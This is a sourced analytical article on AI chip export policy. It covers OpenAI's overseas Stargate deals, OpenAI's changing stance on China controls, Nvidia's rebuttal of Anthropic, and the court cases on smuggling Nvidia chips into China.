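OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, six days before the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the Diffusion Rule. The program extends Stargate, the company's data-center venture with Oracle and SoftBank, to other countries. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centers, provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture, and raise a fund for start-ups. It aimed for ten projects in the first phase. Partner countries would help pay for the infrastructure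 and invest in Stargate.

OpenAI again described its purpose as spreading democratic AI. It gave examples similar to those in March but no longer mentioned governments using AI to coerce other states. It also had a commercial motive, since it needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). The day after the launch, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD urged senators to champion exports of AI chips, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*.

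The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published later that month, announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 200 megawatts would power about 140,000 of them, nearly three times the UAE's cap under the Diffusion Rule. The full gigawatt would power about 700,000. A large American cloud company could have built outside the cap, but only within the rule's 7% limit for any one Tier 2 country.

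OpenAI called the program "rooted in democratic values", and Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* presented the Abu Dhabi project as AI on "democratic rails". But OpenAI's announcement included no promise from the Emirati government about surveillance, political control or users' rights. OpenAI did report that the UAE would invest in Stargate sites in the United States and had already pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the country that year. It also thanked President Trump for making the agreement possible. BIS had required licenses for advanced chips going to the UAE since 2023, so the project depended on his administration's approval.

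Two months after Lehane proposed the test, OpenAI chose the UAE, a hard case for it, as its first partner and did not show publicly how the country had passed. This suggests that a country's wealth and its relations with Washington can get it chips without any visible judgment about democracy, though it does not prove that the UAE will misuse the data center.

OpenAI did set other conditions. In its security policy for the program, published the same month, it said that everyone with access to its models would need its approval, and that it would review each new model before deploying it abroad because some might be too risky for certain locations. In a later policy on adapting ChatGPT to other countries, OpenAI said that the human rights principles in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, also apply to these projects.

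These conditions cover OpenAI's own models and would not stop a government from running another developer's model on other chips in the same country. At a panel in Malaysia that May, G42's technology chief argued that countries seeking technological autonomy would have to be inventive, for example by using open-source models for particular purposes (Fortune, 2025).

Other critics worried instead that the United States would have too much say. Sherwood News saw a problem with Washington in effect approving another country's "sovereign" AI project. Lehane's tiers would have made such approval official policy.

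OpenAI later came closer to judging how its partners are governed. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI acknowledged that some important American allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In such cases it would consider democratic governance, individual rights and oversight as well as strategic alignment, and it could suspend or end a partnership. It ruled out mass domestic surveillance. This test is more demanding than the one in March 2025, but OpenAI would be applying it to its own customers. The test also covers national security and law enforcement uses of OpenAI's technology, and would not govern who can buy chips.

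### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI said less about China over time. In March 2025, Lehane asked for strict export controls on China and suggested new ones. In October 2025, the company asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. A federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 had a single line on the subject, asking the government to "strengthen export controls" without naming China, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*.

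Congress, by contrast, moved in July 2026 to add the three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Supporters of the bills had counted on OpenAI's help. On October 20, Politico reported that the company had stopped pressing for strict limits. Stan quotes one of Politico's sources, a congressional aide, who said OpenAI's officials had been "with us on this" but that their position had become "a bit more fuzzy". A lobbyist said nobody wanted to challenge the president at that moment.

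Politico relied on unnamed aides and lobbyists, some of whom wanted OpenAI's support and had reason to complain when they didn't get it. The June framework fits their account, but one vague line could also mean OpenAI was focused on other issues.

OpenAI had business reasons to avoid a fight with Nvidia, which opposed the measures. OpenAI depends on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026. Stan reports that in August Nvidia agreed to be the only chip supplier at an Ohio data center that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for its first phase. Nvidia is also a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, so both companies benefit if the government allows chip exports there. Anthropic supports the bills despite its own investment agreement with Nvidia, but it can rely partly on Amazon's and Google's chips.

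Within a month of Politico's report, OpenAI seemed to have changed course. Seyfferth's *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (2026), a German article of November 13, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was backing an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips. Two days earlier, IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) described senior lawmakers from both parties pressing for tighter controls after allegations involving Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

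The timing suggests that OpenAI responded to the change in politics. The midterm elections were over, and the allegations had made Nvidia a less useful ally and tougher controls easier to support. OpenAI still had financial ties to Nvidia, so those ties cannot fully explain its earlier silence. Its backing for tougher controls in November also fits what Lehane wrote about China in 2025, and Bloomberg's report concerned only the China part of his plan. OpenAI's own overseas projects have gone ahead through agreements with individual governments, without needing the tiers.

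## Nvidia's rebuttal and the evidence on chip smuggling

Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic over export controls became public in the spring of 2025. On April 30, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its comment on the Diffusion Rule that smugglers had been "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps" and "packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for video games and AI.

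Nvidia replied the next day. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, a spokesperson said American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales that large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" are smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters. The spokesperson also said China had half of the world's AI researchers and highly capable experts at every layer of the technology, and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic stood by its comment and said shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

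Nvidia, like Anthropic, had money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told members of Congress that the rule would force Nvidia to retreat from markets around the world. Nvidia's point about Chinese researchers is relevant to whether export controls can hold China back, but it is not evidence against smuggling. Good researchers still need chips, so a country with many good researchers has more reason to smuggle chips.

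### The cases Anthropic cited

The fake pregnancy and the lobsters were both real cases, but neither involved AI chips. Combs's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate* traces them to the technology news sites in Anthropic's footnotes. In 2022 Chinese customs officers stopped a woman with a false belly and found 202 Intel processors and nine mobile phones. The processors were Alder Lake models, made for ordinary personal computers. Since Chinese officers made the seizure, she was presumably evading Chinese import rules rather than American export controls.

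In the 2023 case, Hong Kong authorities stopped people moving 70 graphics cards in a box of live lobsters. The headline Anthropic cited identifies the cards as Nvidia's, but Combs judged that the goods in both cases were far too weak for serious AI work. He also noted that one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems is about the size of a car. Nvidia was therefore right that nobody hides such a system under a coat, but it also sells AI chips small enough to ship individually.

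Anthropic also described an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. By Anthropic's figures, an H100 cost about $23,500, roughly a hundred times as much, so the smuggled chips were almost certainly not AI accelerators. The operation also began two years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China.

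The Singapore case was much more relevant. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters headline it cited calls this a fraud case, and prosecutors had not yet proved the allegation when Anthropic filed its comment. Anthropic also cited a January 2025 report in The Information that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million, enough for about 4,000 H100s.

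Nvidia answered only Anthropic's weakest evidence, which Anthropic had presented first. It did not address Anthropic's main claim, that Chinese buyers were getting AI chips by the server-load through intermediary companies in other countries.

### What American prosecutors have found

The clearest proof of AI chip smuggling is a guilty plea from Texas. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At Anthropic's price, that would be at most about 6,800 chips, not all of which reached China. More than $50 million of the money came from China.

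Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. In the complaint against Gong, prosecutors allege that straw buyers, who hide the real customer, bought Nvidia chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN". The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

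The evidence in the other large cases comes from criminal charges. In November 2025 prosecutors accused four people of using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any real estate, to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China. Officials stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

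The largest case, from March 2026, concerns servers that Supermicro, an American company, builds around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

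The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

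Gerut also describes a smaller alleged smuggling attempt that failed. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million, using fake buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

### How many chips reached China

Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught, so the real total is probably higher. But the larger figures are based on weaker evidence and count different things.

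The highest reported number of smuggled chips comes from The Information. Grunewald cites its report that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The Information attributed this to two people who know her. The chips were reportedly worth at least $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, which is a plausible price for AI hardware. If the report is right, this one network moved almost five times as many chips as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a Tier 2 country over three years.

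The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips into China after the Trump administration tightened controls. Culper Research alleged in May 2026 that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its figure includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as illegal diversion.

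Grunewald's own estimate also combines smuggled and remotely accessed chips, which he says together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The smuggled share must be smaller, because the estimate includes chips rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026. For comparison, he estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the licenses that became available after December 2025.

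The evidence shows that smugglers moved AI chips in commercial quantities, but not whether the total is in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

### Huang's denials

Bloomberg reported on May 17, 2025 that Huang saw "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". If the charges in the Supermicro case are true, servers worth half a billion dollars moved to China in the weeks before that report, including on the day Nvidia mocked Anthropic. Huang repeated the denial on November 20, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests.

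In a letter to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on June 1, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, contrasted these statements with the three prosecutions. She asked what records the company had to support its claim of "no evidence" and whether its board had reviewed its checks on customers. She did not show that Nvidia knew of the schemes, and prosecutors allege that the men in the Supermicro case deceived even Supermicro's compliance staff.

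But Warren pointed out that a seller cannot avoid responsibility by not asking questions. Under BIS guidance, a company that makes a sale despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as if it knew the chips would be diverted.

The dispute over what Nvidia knew then centered on Megaspeed. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". Megaspeed denies smuggling.

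In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

Huang resigned that month, but the board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had found no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). The board kept its own investigation open and set up a committee to oversee export compliance, according to its statement in Tsai's *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang* (2026).

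Huang changed his account on December 3, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Warren challenged him about his earlier denials, he replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

He also testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in some boxes. Nvidia therefore had doubts about one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia five months before Huang's second denial. Those doubts do not prove smuggling, but they make a flat statement that there was no evidence hard to defend.

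By then Huang was claiming only that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof against Megaspeed. In AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blames a supply chain in which the smuggler may be a customer of a customer's customer. Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating Megaspeed, but Huang had conceded Anthropic's broader 2025 argument that intermediaries were getting Nvidia's AI chips into China.

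### Which remedies fit the smuggling routes

Anthropic asked for a lower no-license threshold and more money for enforcement, and later backed chip tracking through the Chip Security Act. The table compares these remedies with the main cases, assuming for comparison that the charges are true.

| Case | Lower no-license threshold | More enforcement money | Chip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Hsu) | Little help; false shipping papers hid the exports | Strong match | Helps if chips sold inside the US have it |
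| Florida | Helps only if set very low | Strong match | Helps if chips sold inside the US have it |
| Supermicro servers | Unnecessary; purchases far exceeded the existing threshold | Helps if inspectors test the servers | Strong match |
| Fake Thai buyers | Unnecessary; the order exceeded the existing threshold | Some help; a company's own checks stopped the order | Unnecessary; nothing shipped |
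| Megaspeed (smuggling unproven) | Unnecessary; purchases far exceeded the existing threshold | Helps find missing chips | Could show where the chips are |

These cases give the least support to a lower threshold. The buyer in the Supermicro case spent about sixty times the $40 million that Anthropic gave as the price of 1,700 H100s. The Diffusion Rule as written would have required a license for purchases on that scale, and officials could then have asked why a little-known company needed so many servers. Grunewald identifies the reported buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm whose servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of power. Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

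The Florida case, by contrast, involved very few chips. An A100 has about a third of an H100's processing performance, so the 400 that reached China were equivalent to about 130 H100s. If each of the ten supercomputers held eight H100s, the whole scheme was equivalent to about 260 H100s, so even a threshold of 500 would not have caught it.

However, the rule never took effect, so these smugglers had no threshold to evade. If it had, the larger buyers might have split their orders among shell companies, and a lower limit would have made that more expensive. These cases don't show how well a lower limit would have worked.

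More enforcement money would help most in cases like those in Texas and Florida, where smugglers got their chips inside the United States. Country tiers, including OpenAI's Tier II for countries with a record of diversion, do little to prevent such purchases. Investigators stopped half of the Florida shipments and seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the Texas case. Congress has since given BIS another $44 million to fight illegal exports, according to Gerut, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Extra inspectors would still need a way to tell a working server from a dummy with a real serial number.

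Tracking could help detect dummies, which cannot report their location. Nvidia has developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate chips. But Huang testified that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and a chip without power cannot report its location either. A smuggler might also disable tracking software, so officials would have to treat a missing signal as a reason to inspect. Tracking would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay in Malaysia, because the chips would be where the exporter said they were. BIS's November 2026 limits on remote access are meant to address such rentals.
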